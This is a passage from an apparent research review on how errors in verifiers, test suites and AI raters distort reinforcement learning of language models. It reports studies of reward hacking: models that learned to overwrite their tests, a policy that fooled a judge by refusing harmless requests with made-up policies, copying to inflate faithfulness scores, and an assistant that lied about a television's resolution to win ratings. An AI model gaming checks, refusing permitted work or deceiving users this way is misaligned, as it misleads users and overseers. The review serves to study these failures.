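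Whether a model learns to exploit an error also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When the checker accepted "python" responses only 80 percent of the time, the models learned slowly but did not fully collapse. At 50 percent, they did not exploit the error.

Removing some of a proxy's errors can make the trained model less accurate. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near misses that the checker accepted, allowing only answers above the true value or only answers below it. Both models ended up less accurate, OLMo especially. The researchers suggest that a one-sided range trains a model to overestimate or underestimate.

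A practical drawback of conditional advantage is that computing it requires correct verdicts on a sample of responses and a guess about which feature triggers the error. In the experiments, the researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they didn't have to guess.

### Code tests with natural gaps

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors nobody had planted. The original MBPP tests are so few that some wrong programs pass them. An extended version of MBPP has about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 problems for 400 steps in ten otherwise identical runs, five with the original tests and five with the extra ones. He *preregistered* the main comparison, fixing the question and the standard for answering it before seeing the results.

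Training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests. The models trained on those tests scored 0.20 points worse on extra tests for 292 problems that neither group of models had trained on. The statistical upper bound on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance. The leaky original tests made progress look better than it was but did not measurably harm the models.

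That bound is less reassuring because the models improved so little. They gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and 1.6 to 1.7 on a second collection, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the gain. The final judge was also just a larger test suite, and a maintainer may reject a program that passes every test.

Zhang then used written rules, approved by a person, to examine all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.6 percent were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 61 percent. The rest failed for other reasons, such as extra tests that rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or ran out of time. His first version of the rules had put the figure for wrong programs at 68.8 percent. A developer who treated the extra tests as infallible would have counted roughly twice as many wrong programs as there were.

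An audit before training, which took little compute, predicted where these errors would occur. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per problem and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extra ones. Ranking the problems by this share closely matched ranking them by false positives during training, with a correlation of 0.80 (1 would be a perfect match). On problems the audit had flagged, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1 percent on the rest. The audit is weakest on hard problems, where the untrained model may pass the original tests only once in 16 attempts. It also predicts only where the reward will be wrong, not how much those errors will degrade the model's performance.

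### Wrong answer keys

Persistent errors on individual questions are sometimes more harmful than this. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that training a model on mathematics with an entirely wrong answer key left it 8 to 10 points less accurate than training with a correct one. With a tenth of the key wrong, the loss was 1.5 points. Earlier researchers had reported that a model learns almost as well from an entirely wrong key, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 percent of the supposedly wrong answers in such a key were right, and removed them before measuring the 8 to 10 point loss.

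They found a similar effect with human mistakes. In a sample of 600 training examples for writing database queries, they corrected 372 by hand, with a second person checking each correction. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5 to 12 percent less accurate.

Applying the formula for J to one question at a time suggests why a wrong key does more damage than a leaky test. A leaky test accepts some wrong programs but usually still accepts the right ones, so J stays positive. A wrong key rejects the right answer, so ρ⁻ is 1 and J is zero or negative. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics data, the wrong answers also came from a model similar to the one they trained, so the model they trained often made exactly the mistake the key rewarded.

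### Selecting old errors or learning new ones

Researchers disagree about whether training mainly selects errors a model already makes or teaches it to make them more often. Zhang's evidence favours selection. False positives made up 14.5 percent of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last. In the problem that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, whereas a model that had learned a trick would probably repeat it. Zhang also sampled untrained models on 11 frequent sources of error. Among programs that passed only the original tests, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common before training as after it in 9 of the 11 cases.

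He repeated the study with two other models and later trained both for 800 steps, again without detecting growth. But for one of them, the test was too weak to rule out a moderate increase.

A mathematical argument supports this view. Suppose training maximizes the reward minus a penalty β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use the known solution as their baseline:

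π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x. Two accepted responses have the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same number. The model therefore keeps the mix of accepted errors it started with. If it starts by giving the right answer 40 percent of the time and an accepted wrong answer 10 percent of the time, the ratio stays at four to one. As β approaches zero, the rejected answers disappear, leaving 80 percent right and 20 percent wrong.

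In other experiments, including the one with the "python" trigger, errors grew far beyond their starting share. Gupta and Joshi describe more cases, including experiments by Khalifa and colleagues in which coding models could overwrite the tests. The researchers first trained six models on examples of which 1.2 percent contained such tampering. Two of the six began tampering within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Two of eight models trained without those examples also learned to tamper. Training can therefore amplify an inherited habit, but a model can also pick one up without deliberate contamination.

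Practical training can depart from the filter because it adjusts shared parameters in small steps, often with little or no KL penalty. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive when the share of false positives among accepted responses grows. They assume that the checker never rejects a correct response. Let q be that share, and let s_H, s_G and s_N be the directions in which a change of parameters most quickly raises the log-probability of false positives, correct responses and rejected responses. The share grows if and only if

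(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The second term is never negative. It arises because false positives help to steer training in proportion to how common they already are, so their growth can reinforce itself. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour false positives even more. It is negative, and can outweigh the second term, if learning to do the task properly makes false positives less likely relative to correct responses. The balance can shift as the parameters change, so a share of false positives that is growing at one point in training may shrink later.

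Li and colleagues tested one such effect, the influence of one question on another. They trained a tiny model, with about 100,000 parameters, to multiply single digits. With only 64 questions and 100 possible answers, they could compute every probability exactly. For each question, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer. They kept the number of errors fixed and varied how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

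Suppose the checker wrongly accepts 37 on one question and rejects it on the other 63. Whenever the model answers 37 on one of those 63, training makes that answer less likely. Because all questions use the same parameters, 37 also becomes less likely on the question where the checker accepts it. If the checker accepts 37 on every question, training on each one makes 37 more likely on the others too.

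Before training, the wrong answer that the proxy accepted made up 12.8 percent of the probability the model gave to accepted answers. When each question had its own wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5 percent. When all 64 questions shared one wrong answer, the share averaged 16.0 percent after training, but results varied too much between runs to establish an increase. With larger training steps, the shared error grew in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points, while errors confined to one question still shrank. With even larger steps, the confined errors grew too. When Li and colleagues gave every question its own copy of the model, the number of questions sharing an error no longer made a difference.

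They also compared two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors. Removing a wrong answer that the checker accepted on every question led to 98.7 percent accuracy, while removing scattered errors led to 90.9 percent. With larger training steps, the gap was 38 points. The checker's reward stayed above 97 percent throughout, so it did not show which repair had worked better.

### Scale, duration and type of error

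Model size does not explain why Egashira and colleagues saw accuracy collapse and Zhang did not. The collapse occurred in a model with 1.7 billion parameters, barely larger than Zhang's, and in one with 32 billion. But Zhang tested nothing above 1.5 billion, so a larger model might exploit natural gaps in code tests that his models could not.

Training length alone does not explain the difference either. The planted near-miss errors took over within about 50 steps, while Zhang saw no growth in 400 or 800. Some natural errors take longer to appear. Gupta and Joshi report that reward began to drift away from true performance around step 250 with a logic checker and around step 450 with an AI judge. A short run can therefore miss an exploit, but Zhang's longer runs passed both points.

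The type of error fits the results better. "Python" worked on every question, and overwriting the tests works on many coding tasks. A wrong program that passes the three tests for one MBPP problem is usually useless on the next, so the model has no general habit to learn. Li and colleagues propose a version of this explanation as a hypothesis but have not measured how widely errors are shared in the earlier studies. Their tiny model also doesn't exactly reproduce Zhang's result, in which errors confined to one question mostly stayed level instead of shrinking.

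The studies also differ in how much the models changed. Egashira and colleagues' training raised Qwen's accuracy from about 21 to 86 percent when the checker was perfect, while Zhang's models gained two or three points. Zhang's models may have learned too little for an exploit to spread. An experiment with natural errors and much larger gains would help distinguish this explanation from one based on the type of error.

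Across 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi find that the kind of error affects training more than its frequency. Random errors usually only delay learning. False positives that a model can trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, while systematic errors that it cannot trigger either gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect. The starting model also matters, because it determines whether the trigger ever comes up during training. Models that could overwrite their evaluator were most likely to succeed in doing so when they received little reward for solving the task. The evidence is narrow, however. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, most tasks were mathematical, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters.

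A developer cannot tell from the training record alone which kind of error the model is exploiting. Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, responses, verdicts and everything computed from them are statistically the same whether all accepted responses are correct or some are wrong, because the true answers never influence the record. Any alarm based on the record would go off equally often in both cases. For the same reason, no correction based only on the record can guarantee fewer false positives without risking the loss of correct responses. Zhang needed a second set of tests to find the false positives, and then a set of human-approved rules to learn that about half of them were not errors.

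## AI raters in place of human raters

Many tasks, such as giving medical advice or writing stories, have no answer key or test suite, so developers who train models on them usually rely on an AI rater. The rater's errors are harder to find than those of a mathematics checker because no program can compute the right verdict. Developers usually check an AI rater by comparing its verdicts with people's on a fixed set of responses.

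### Agreement on a fixed set of responses

Raw agreement, the share of responses on which two raters give the same verdict, can be high by chance alone. Suppose a person and an AI rater each accept 90 percent of responses. Even if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of responses. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

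Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, 82 percent agreement gives a kappa of 0, 91 percent gives 0.5, and perfect agreement gives 1.

AI raters do very well when they only have to compare a response with a known answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), gpt-oss-120b reached the same verdict as strict text matching on 96.6 percent of 1,770 outcomes, with a kappa of 0.94. Agreement with people on less clear-cut questions can be much lower. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), a small study of a chatbot that explains policies to students, GPT-5.4 rated answers on a scale from 0 to 2. Its average score for sticking to the source documents was 1.67, close to the human average of 1.63, but kappa was only 0.40. For correctness, its average was 1.44, compared with 1.24 for the human raters, and kappa was 0.14.

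An AI rater can estimate average accuracy correctly even when many of its individual verdicts are wrong. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) tested AI raters on questions about perovskite solar cells. One rater, given retrieved passages, put the overall accuracy of the answers at 20.8 percent, close to the true figure of 20.4 percent. But it rejected 33.2 percent of the correct answers and accepted 8.9 percent of the wrong ones. These errors nearly cancelled in the average because wrong answers were about four times as common as correct ones, but about a third of the answers the rater accepted were wrong.

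People disagree with each other, which limits how often an AI rater can agree with them. *Automated Call for Action* (2026) reports that Zheng and colleagues found GPT-4 agreed with human preferences on open-ended chat questions more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. If people's errors are independent, 80 percent agreement means each person errs about 11 percent of the time. By this estimate, an AI rater with 80 percent agreement errs about as often as a person.

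A single AI rater is not equivalent to many human raters in training. The errors of many people partly cancel, while one AI rater can repeat the same mistake across a million verdicts.

Developers also use AI raters to rank systems, which requires less accuracy on each response. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five AI judges with human votes on 4,000 contests between nine systems. It measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Two judges had a tau of 0.889, meaning they reversed 2 of the 36 pairs. Two others reversed 6, and the last reversed 15, not much better than the 18 expected from a random ranking. Two low-cost models agreed with the human votes more closely than two larger, more expensive models from Anthropic.

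### Known biases

Some of the errors AI judges make are random. Haldar and Hockenmaier found in *Rating Roulette* that AI judges often give the same text different scores on different runs. Averaging several runs reduces random errors but not systematic ones.

Zheng and colleagues found that AI raters favor longer responses and are affected by the order in which two responses appear. AI raters also tend to give higher scores than people do. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), people gave a set of explanations an average of 4.01 for comprehensibility, while models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave 4.46 and 4.77. The paper links these higher scores to a known preference for fluent, well-structured text. Raising every score by the same amount does no harm under GRPO, but a policy can change its style to score higher for fluency.

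Researchers have found that AI judges recognize and favour their own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) mentions later work that traces this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, so it may extend to text by similar models. Self-preference is easy to confuse with leniency. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small Claude model scored its own answers 0.10 higher than another model's. The difference disappeared when a stronger Claude model judged the same answers, but the stronger judge also found many more unsupported claims in both sets, so the small model had apparently been lenient in general.

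An AI rater's verdicts can also depend on whether it checks a rubric's criteria all at once or one at a time. A rubric may have a dozen criteria or more, and checking them all in one call is much cheaper than making a call for each. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods. When a judge with 3 billion parameters checked the whole list at once, it accepted more criteria, especially near the beginning and in the middle of the list. It accepted more of the criteria that responses met, but also more of those they didn't. A judge with 20 billion parameters was much less affected.

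### Errors that AI raters share

If raters make independent errors, a developer can remove many of them by taking a majority vote. If three such raters are each wrong 20 percent of the time, the majority will be wrong only 10.4 percent of the time, and all three will be wrong together only 0.8 percent of the time. If the raters always make the same mistakes, both figures are 20 percent.

AI raters from different companies can share errors because they learned from much of the same text, as *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* argues. Developers also train some models on the outputs of other models, which can pass on those models' tendencies.

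A vote among AI judges does not always correct their errors. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two human annotators independently agreed that an AI agent had committed to an action too early in ten cases. Both AI judges passed all ten, so a vote between them would have caught none. The benchmark's own scoring program failed all ten. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the majority vote of five judges reversed 4 of the 36 pairs, while the two best judges each reversed 2. Voting did help in a study cited by *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, where a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human raters better than one large judge.

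*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes how doubts that several judges share lead the trained model to refuse, even when a jury of judges supplies the reward. The judges may score one kind of response only slightly higher than another, but the model learns to produce the higher-scoring kind every time. The study also found that an exploit tied to one answer stayed within the training questions, while an exploit tied to a form of response carried over to new ones. This fits the earlier explanation of why a trick word spread through a model and isolated errors in code tests did not.

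### Similar agreement, different policies

Liu and colleagues tested whether agreement on fixed responses predicts how well a judge works in training. Their gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and they used these scores to train two types of proxy judge. *Non-reasoning* judges learned to give a score directly. *Reasoning* judges write out their thinking first, which most learned by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. They were then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores.

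The researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 examples, using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. In the table, 100 is perfect agreement. They then used the judges to train three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and had the gold judge score the trained models' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

| Proxy judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
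|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Fell |
| Same, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, no imitation of the gold judge | 86.0 | Fell |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, imitated the gold judge | 85.9 | Rose |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, imitated the gold judge | 89.3 | Rose |

A developer who chose the judge with the highest agreement would have picked the non-reasoning judge with rubrics, and the policies would have become worse according to the gold judge. Two reasoning judges with nearly the same agreement (86.0 and 85.9) produced opposite results. How a judge will rate responses that a policy has not yet learned to write cannot be predicted from its agreement on fixed responses.

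Nearly all the policies eventually earned close to the maximum score from their own training judges. Larger non-reasoning judges let the gold score peak higher and fall later, but neither they nor a penalty on KL divergence prevented the fall. More reasoning by the judge helped. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge whose reasoning averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and the policies trained against the version that reasoned least declined the most.

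In training with the best reasoning judges, the gold score rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. The researchers read more than 100 responses from one model trained this way, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it had learned to fool the gold judge. Every response used the made-up policies mentioned earlier to refuse a harmless request and added text praising the refusal. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against this pattern, but the judge still gave these responses high scores.

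The policy also received inflated scores from a judge not used in its training. Arena-Hard is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6 percent on its creative-writing questions, compared with 85.2 percent for Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1 percent on its difficult general prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 86.2 percent on those prompts, almost level with OpenAI's o3. The policies based on the two Qwen models scored lower on Arena-Hard, so the starting model mattered here as well.

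A stronger model, new prompts and a judge from a different family are therefore not enough to confirm that a policy has improved. The researchers discovered the problem by reading the responses. Someone who asks for an essay on good habits and gets a refusal can see the failure without a benchmark.

Shared errors may explain part of the result. A judge that imitates the gold judge's reasoning can pick up its errors, and a policy that learns to fool the imitator can then fool the gold judge too. This would explain why policies trained with the reasoning judges that had not imitated the gold judge fooled only their own judges. But GPT-4.1 had not taught any of the judges, so imitation can't be the whole explanation.

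A similar failure can occur by accident. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on factual questions, as scored by an AI judge, jumped from about 5 to 95 percent around step 400. The model had learned a formatting style that the judge accepted, and only 6.7 percent of the responses the judge marked correct contained the reference answer. Other models and reward combinations in the same experiments looked normal. The researchers could check responses against reference answers, which developers usually lack when training a model on open-ended tasks.

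### A rubric misapplied

A rubric breaks a broad judgment into narrower questions, such as whether a medical answer mentions a certain warning sign. This gives the AI rater less room for vague impressions, but the rater may still misapply a criterion, for example by accepting an answer that names a drug when the rubric also requires the dose. The rubric may also omit something important, such as a penalty for false statements, so that even a rater that applies it perfectly can reward a bad answer.

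Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. An AI rater, the *verifier*, scored each response against a rubric specific to its prompt, and the reward was the share of the rubric's weight that the verifier awarded. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. The gold judge was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics to the same responses. Any difference between the verifier's reward and the panel's therefore came from how they applied the rubric.

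Before training, the researchers compared each verifier with the panel's majority on responses to 1,000 prompts in each field. The weak verifier agreed with the panel on 82.9 percent of medical criteria and 75.8 percent of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed on 92.1 percent in both fields.

During training, they compared the policy's responses at checkpoints 25 steps apart, using 300 test prompts in each field. Their *exploitation rate* is the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects:

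exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

The sums run over all criteria and prompts, and w is the weight of a criterion. N is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but did not at the previous checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. If the verifier newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the exploitation rate is 40 percent. The measure is conservative because a criterion that only two panel members reject doesn't count as exploited.

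With the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. The verifier's reward climbed steeply while the panel's reward levelled off. With the strong verifier, the two rewards stayed close. The exploitation rate showed no upward trend, staying between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science. With the weak verifier in medicine, the exploitation rate also rose by about 25 percentage points for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, although the panel gave the larger policies higher scores.

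The rates are much higher than the verifiers' overall error rates. The weak verifier wrongly credited 10.3 percent of all medical criteria before training, yet 39 percent of the first new credits were wrong. New credits probably include many borderline cases. The rate can also rise because real improvement slows down. If a policy gains 60 correct credits and 40 wrong ones in one interval, the rate is 40 percent. If it later gains only 20 correct and 40 wrong, the rate is 67 percent, although it is exploiting the verifier no faster than before.

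Scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, support the conclusion that the weakly supervised policy got worse. Physicians wrote the benchmark's rubrics, but GPT-4.1 applied them. The policy's score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With training under the strong verifier, the score rose to about 0.32 and stayed there.

GPT-5.4 described why a verifier had wrongly given credit in each of 53,447 cases. In 36 percent of them, the verifier had accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In 35 percent, it had given credit for something the response only implied or left out. In 29 percent, it had accepted a related but different point. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in almost the same proportions for both.

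The panel could share those mistakes. To check the panel, the researchers compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to identifying passes and identifying failures and reaches 100 for perfect agreement. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3. The strong verifier's scores fell in the same range, at 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. The weak verifier scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

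By this measure, experts would have no reason to prefer the panel's verdicts to the strong verifier's. The panel's reward and the strong verifier's reward could therefore match closely partly because the two share errors. Unanimous panel verdicts, with scores of 80.5 and 80.3, matched the experts no better than the best single members did, so pooling three companies' models removed few of the errors that experts would notice. The experts judged responses from older GPT-4 models, and nobody asked them whether the newly trained policies had improved.

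### A rubric that omits what matters

Mahmoud and colleagues then had the same three panel models judge responses from before and after training with the strong verifier, this time without the rubric. The models scored overall quality and qualities such as accuracy and relevance from 1 to 7. In medicine, judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4 percent.

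Without the rubric, the panel's scores for completeness rose by 1.07 points, but its scores fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 for overall quality. Overall quality fell less with a better verifier. In a comparison across all four training runs, it fell in medicine by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively.

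The weighting of the rubrics is a likely reason. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2 percent of the weight went to things a response should contain, and 8.6 percent to verified correctness or things it should avoid. Rubric writers can easily list the facts a good medical answer mentions, but it is nearly impossible to anticipate every false or irrelevant statement. A policy can therefore raise its reward by adding material. Under the strong verifier, medical responses became 2.8 times as long, and the number of incorrect claims rose as training progressed. The trained policy met 42.5 percent of the criteria about what to include, up from 27.6 percent, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. These are correlations. The researchers did not test the cause by training a policy with rebalanced rubrics.

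The judges without a rubric were not neutral either, because their instructions told them to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate response to a long list with several errors. They would naturally be stricter about length and accuracy than judges whose rubric barely mentioned either. No one has tested whether doctors or patients would also prefer the original model's answers.

### A warning signal from the policy itself

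Running three advanced models on every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues proposed a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*, which measures how far the policy has learned to write without the rubric what it would write if it could see the rubric. This differs from the gap between the proxy and the final judge.

The policy first writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then compute how likely the same policy would be to write each of those responses with and without the rubric:

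Δ = average of [log-probability without rubric − log-probability with rubric]

The log-probabilities are averaged per token, so long responses do not count for more. Δ is normally negative, because the policy is more likely to write these responses when it is given the rubric. As the policy learns to meet the criteria without the rubric, Δ moves towards zero. If Δ stalls or moves away from zero while the reward keeps rising, the policy is probably earning reward in some way other than meeting the criteria.

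Δ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 in all four runs. With the weak verifiers, Δ peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's reward. The verifier's reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it did not show when to stop. In medical runs with policies of three sizes, stopping at the peak of Δ would have lost at most 0.13 percent of the best panel reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 percent for stopping at the peak of the verifier's reward. The improvement was small because the panel's reward fell only slightly after its peak.

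This signal can show that a policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not what the rubric omits. With the strong verifier, Δ kept moving towards zero until the end of training, so a developer watching only Δ would have seen nothing wrong. Yet the judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

### Rewards for supported claims

Systems that search for documents and answer from them face a narrower version of the same problem. They are often rewarded for faithfulness, the extent to which the documents support the answer. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) trained models with GRPO on such a reward and found that copying was the easiest way to earn it. A copied sentence almost always has support, whether or not it answers the question, so an AI rater can reward copying without misreading anything. The reward reached 98.9 out of 100, while answers shrank from 74 to 14 words and exact match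 with the reference answers fell from 45.5 to 27.6.

A KL penalty limited the damage, unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiment. With the penalty, the reward reached 92.3, answers averaged 60 words and exact match was 41.8. GRPO makes copying hard to unlearn because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so a copied sentence in a high-scoring answer becomes more likely along with the useful ones.

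Another reward for factual support pushed answers in the opposite direction. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reran FactGRPO, a method that gives credit for each supported claim. The policy raised its reward by adding claims that were true but irrelevant. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, dropped sharply according to two AI graders. Both rewards measured support but gave too little weight to whether the answer was useful.

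An AI judge's criteria can also leave out truth. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) optimized a procedure for proposing hypotheses to score well with an AI judge that rewarded novelty. The researchers could check each hypothesis against recorded experiments on neural-network designs. They compared the optimized procedure with a simple request, using a type of hypothesis that both often produced. With one model, the optimized procedure was right 49 percent of the time and the simple request 65 percent. With a second model, the figures were 52 and 89 percent, and with a third there was little difference. The optimized procedure came from a single run, so its failures may not be typical.

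### Accurate judges and useful judges

A less accurate judge can also train a better policy. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that gave a true-or-false verdict on each criterion with judges that gave a rating from 0 to 10. They measured accuracy against the majority vote of three stronger models and used GPT-OSS-120B to grade the trained policies. With GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings tested but led to higher-scoring policies in seven of eight comparisons.

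Ratings probably did better because they produced fewer ties, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same score. Most of the improvements were small. On HealthBench, for example, one policy scored 0.164 with ratings and 0.158 with true-or-false verdicts, a difference well within the variation between runs.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, judges that gave their verdict before explaining it produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, a wrong critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning helps, but their judges were specially trained to reason about scores, while Zhang and colleagues only changed the instructions.

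Checking all criteria in one call led to better policies in only 6 of 16 comparisons and usually made the judge less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues also used single calls. They repeated part of their comparison with medical experts, this time with a separate call for each criterion, and agreement changed by less than 1.5 points. The leniency of small judges therefore probably does not explain their results.

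GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B come from the same family, so a policy that learned to satisfy the smaller model may have benefited from preferences the two models share. Zhang and colleagues' finding that accuracy and usefulness diverge would be more convincing if human raters had compared the policies.

### People as final judges

The strongest results against AI raters come from experiments in which other AI models gave the final verdict. Results can be more favourable to AI raters when people give the verdict. In the 2022 *Constitutional AI* experiment, crowdworkers judged an assistant trained with AI feedback on harmfulness to be less harmful than one trained with human feedback, at a similar level of helpfulness. People still provided the helpfulness feedback for both assistants.

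A policy can also overoptimize a reward model trained on human comparisons, as in the 2020 summarization experiment. A decline under an AI rater therefore does not by itself show that human feedback would have worked better. A fair test would compare a proxy trained on people's verdicts with one trained on an AI model's verdicts.

People have also confirmed improvements from AI judges in search systems. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz) cites experiments with systems submitted to TREC RAG 2024, a shared test of systems that answer questions from documents. Researchers used an AI judge to reorder the documents that several systems had retrieved, and human assessors found that the new order put more relevant documents near the top. This is mild optimization, since the judge selects among existing documents and no policy learns to write new ones for it.

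AI raters can compare systems well enough, and far more cheaply than human raters. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) compared 62 versions of a search system in four weeks for $800. On four public benchmarks, its rankings correlated with rankings based on human judgments at between 0.69 and 0.95. After allowing for uncertainty in the human judgments, there were meaningful differences between the AI and human judgments on only 7 of 220 pairs of systems. *NormasTCU* (2026) tested relevance judgments on Portuguese-language documents and found that AI raters scored too high but could still offer a stable basis for ranking systems when only one human annotator was available.

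Human checks of an AI rater sometimes measure how often it rejects correct answers, which is a less dangerous error than accepting wrong ones. *s3* (2025), which describes a search agent trained with reinforcement learning, reports that its automatic measure of accuracy accepted 96.4 percent of the answers that people had judged correct. This figure does not show how many wrong answers the measure also accepted.

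Dietz mainly objects that researchers usually test AI judges on systems that do not use them. Once developers build the same judges into their systems or train on the judges' verdicts, the earlier test no longer applies. She compares this to defining relevant documents as the top 20 results of BM25, a standard keyword-search method. BM25 would then get a perfect score without being a perfect search engine. An AI judge's agreement with human raters can also decline without any training against the judge. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this *judge drift* and attributes it to changes in users' behaviour, in an application's policies or in the cases the judge is given.

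Dietz argues that using several judges, hiding their labels or changing their instructions offers limited protection, because developers can build each of these measures into their systems too. Human judgment is harder to build in, because people can still reject new responses that fool a model of their past verdicts. Dietz therefore recommends collecting new human judgments on current systems in every round of evaluation.

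## Final verdicts that depend on later consequences

Fresh human judgments can still mislead a developer if people give them too early, because the same person can approve an answer today and condemn it after acting on it. A homeowner may be happy with advice on sealing a roof until the first heavy rain. A second opinion on the day of the repair would probably have been just as favourable, because it had not rained yet.

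This is Y₀ − Y₁ in the earlier breakdown, the part of the gap that comes from evidence missing at the time of scoring. If people's forecasts were too high as often as too low, this part would average zero. But training can push it in one direction, because the response influences what people expect.

### Ratings before and after a purchase

A person gives *foresight feedback* before the consequences of a response are known and *hindsight feedback* afterwards. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in an imaginary online shop. In one example, a customer needs an 8K television and wants the cheapest one. Two of the shop's three televisions have 8K resolution, and they cost $1,860 and $1,438. The third costs $1,010, and its resolution is not specified. The shopping assistant can see this information, but the customer can't.

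An assistant trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the $1,010 television had 8K resolution, and the customer chose it. At that moment, the customer had good reason to give a high rating. An assistant trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 model.

Liang and colleagues explain the difference with two averages. Let s be the state of the world, such as which features each television has, and z be the customer's state of mind after the conversation. U(s, z) is the customer's expected benefit in world s, given what someone in state of mind z will then do.

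Foresight value = average of U(s, z) over the worlds the customer expects, given z

Hindsight value = average of U(s, z) over the worlds a simulator generates

The conversation affects the hindsight value only through what the customer does, but it affects the foresight value through what the customer expects as well. An assistant can therefore raise the foresight value by making the customer too optimistic.

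Suppose a suitable purchase is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. The customer wants an 8K television, but the only television in stock lacks 8K. If the assistant says so, the customer leaves, and the foresight value and the real value are both 0. If the assistant lies and the customer is 95 percent sure that the television has 8K, the customer buys it. The foresight value is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 but the real value is −1, so training on foresight feedback rewards the lie.

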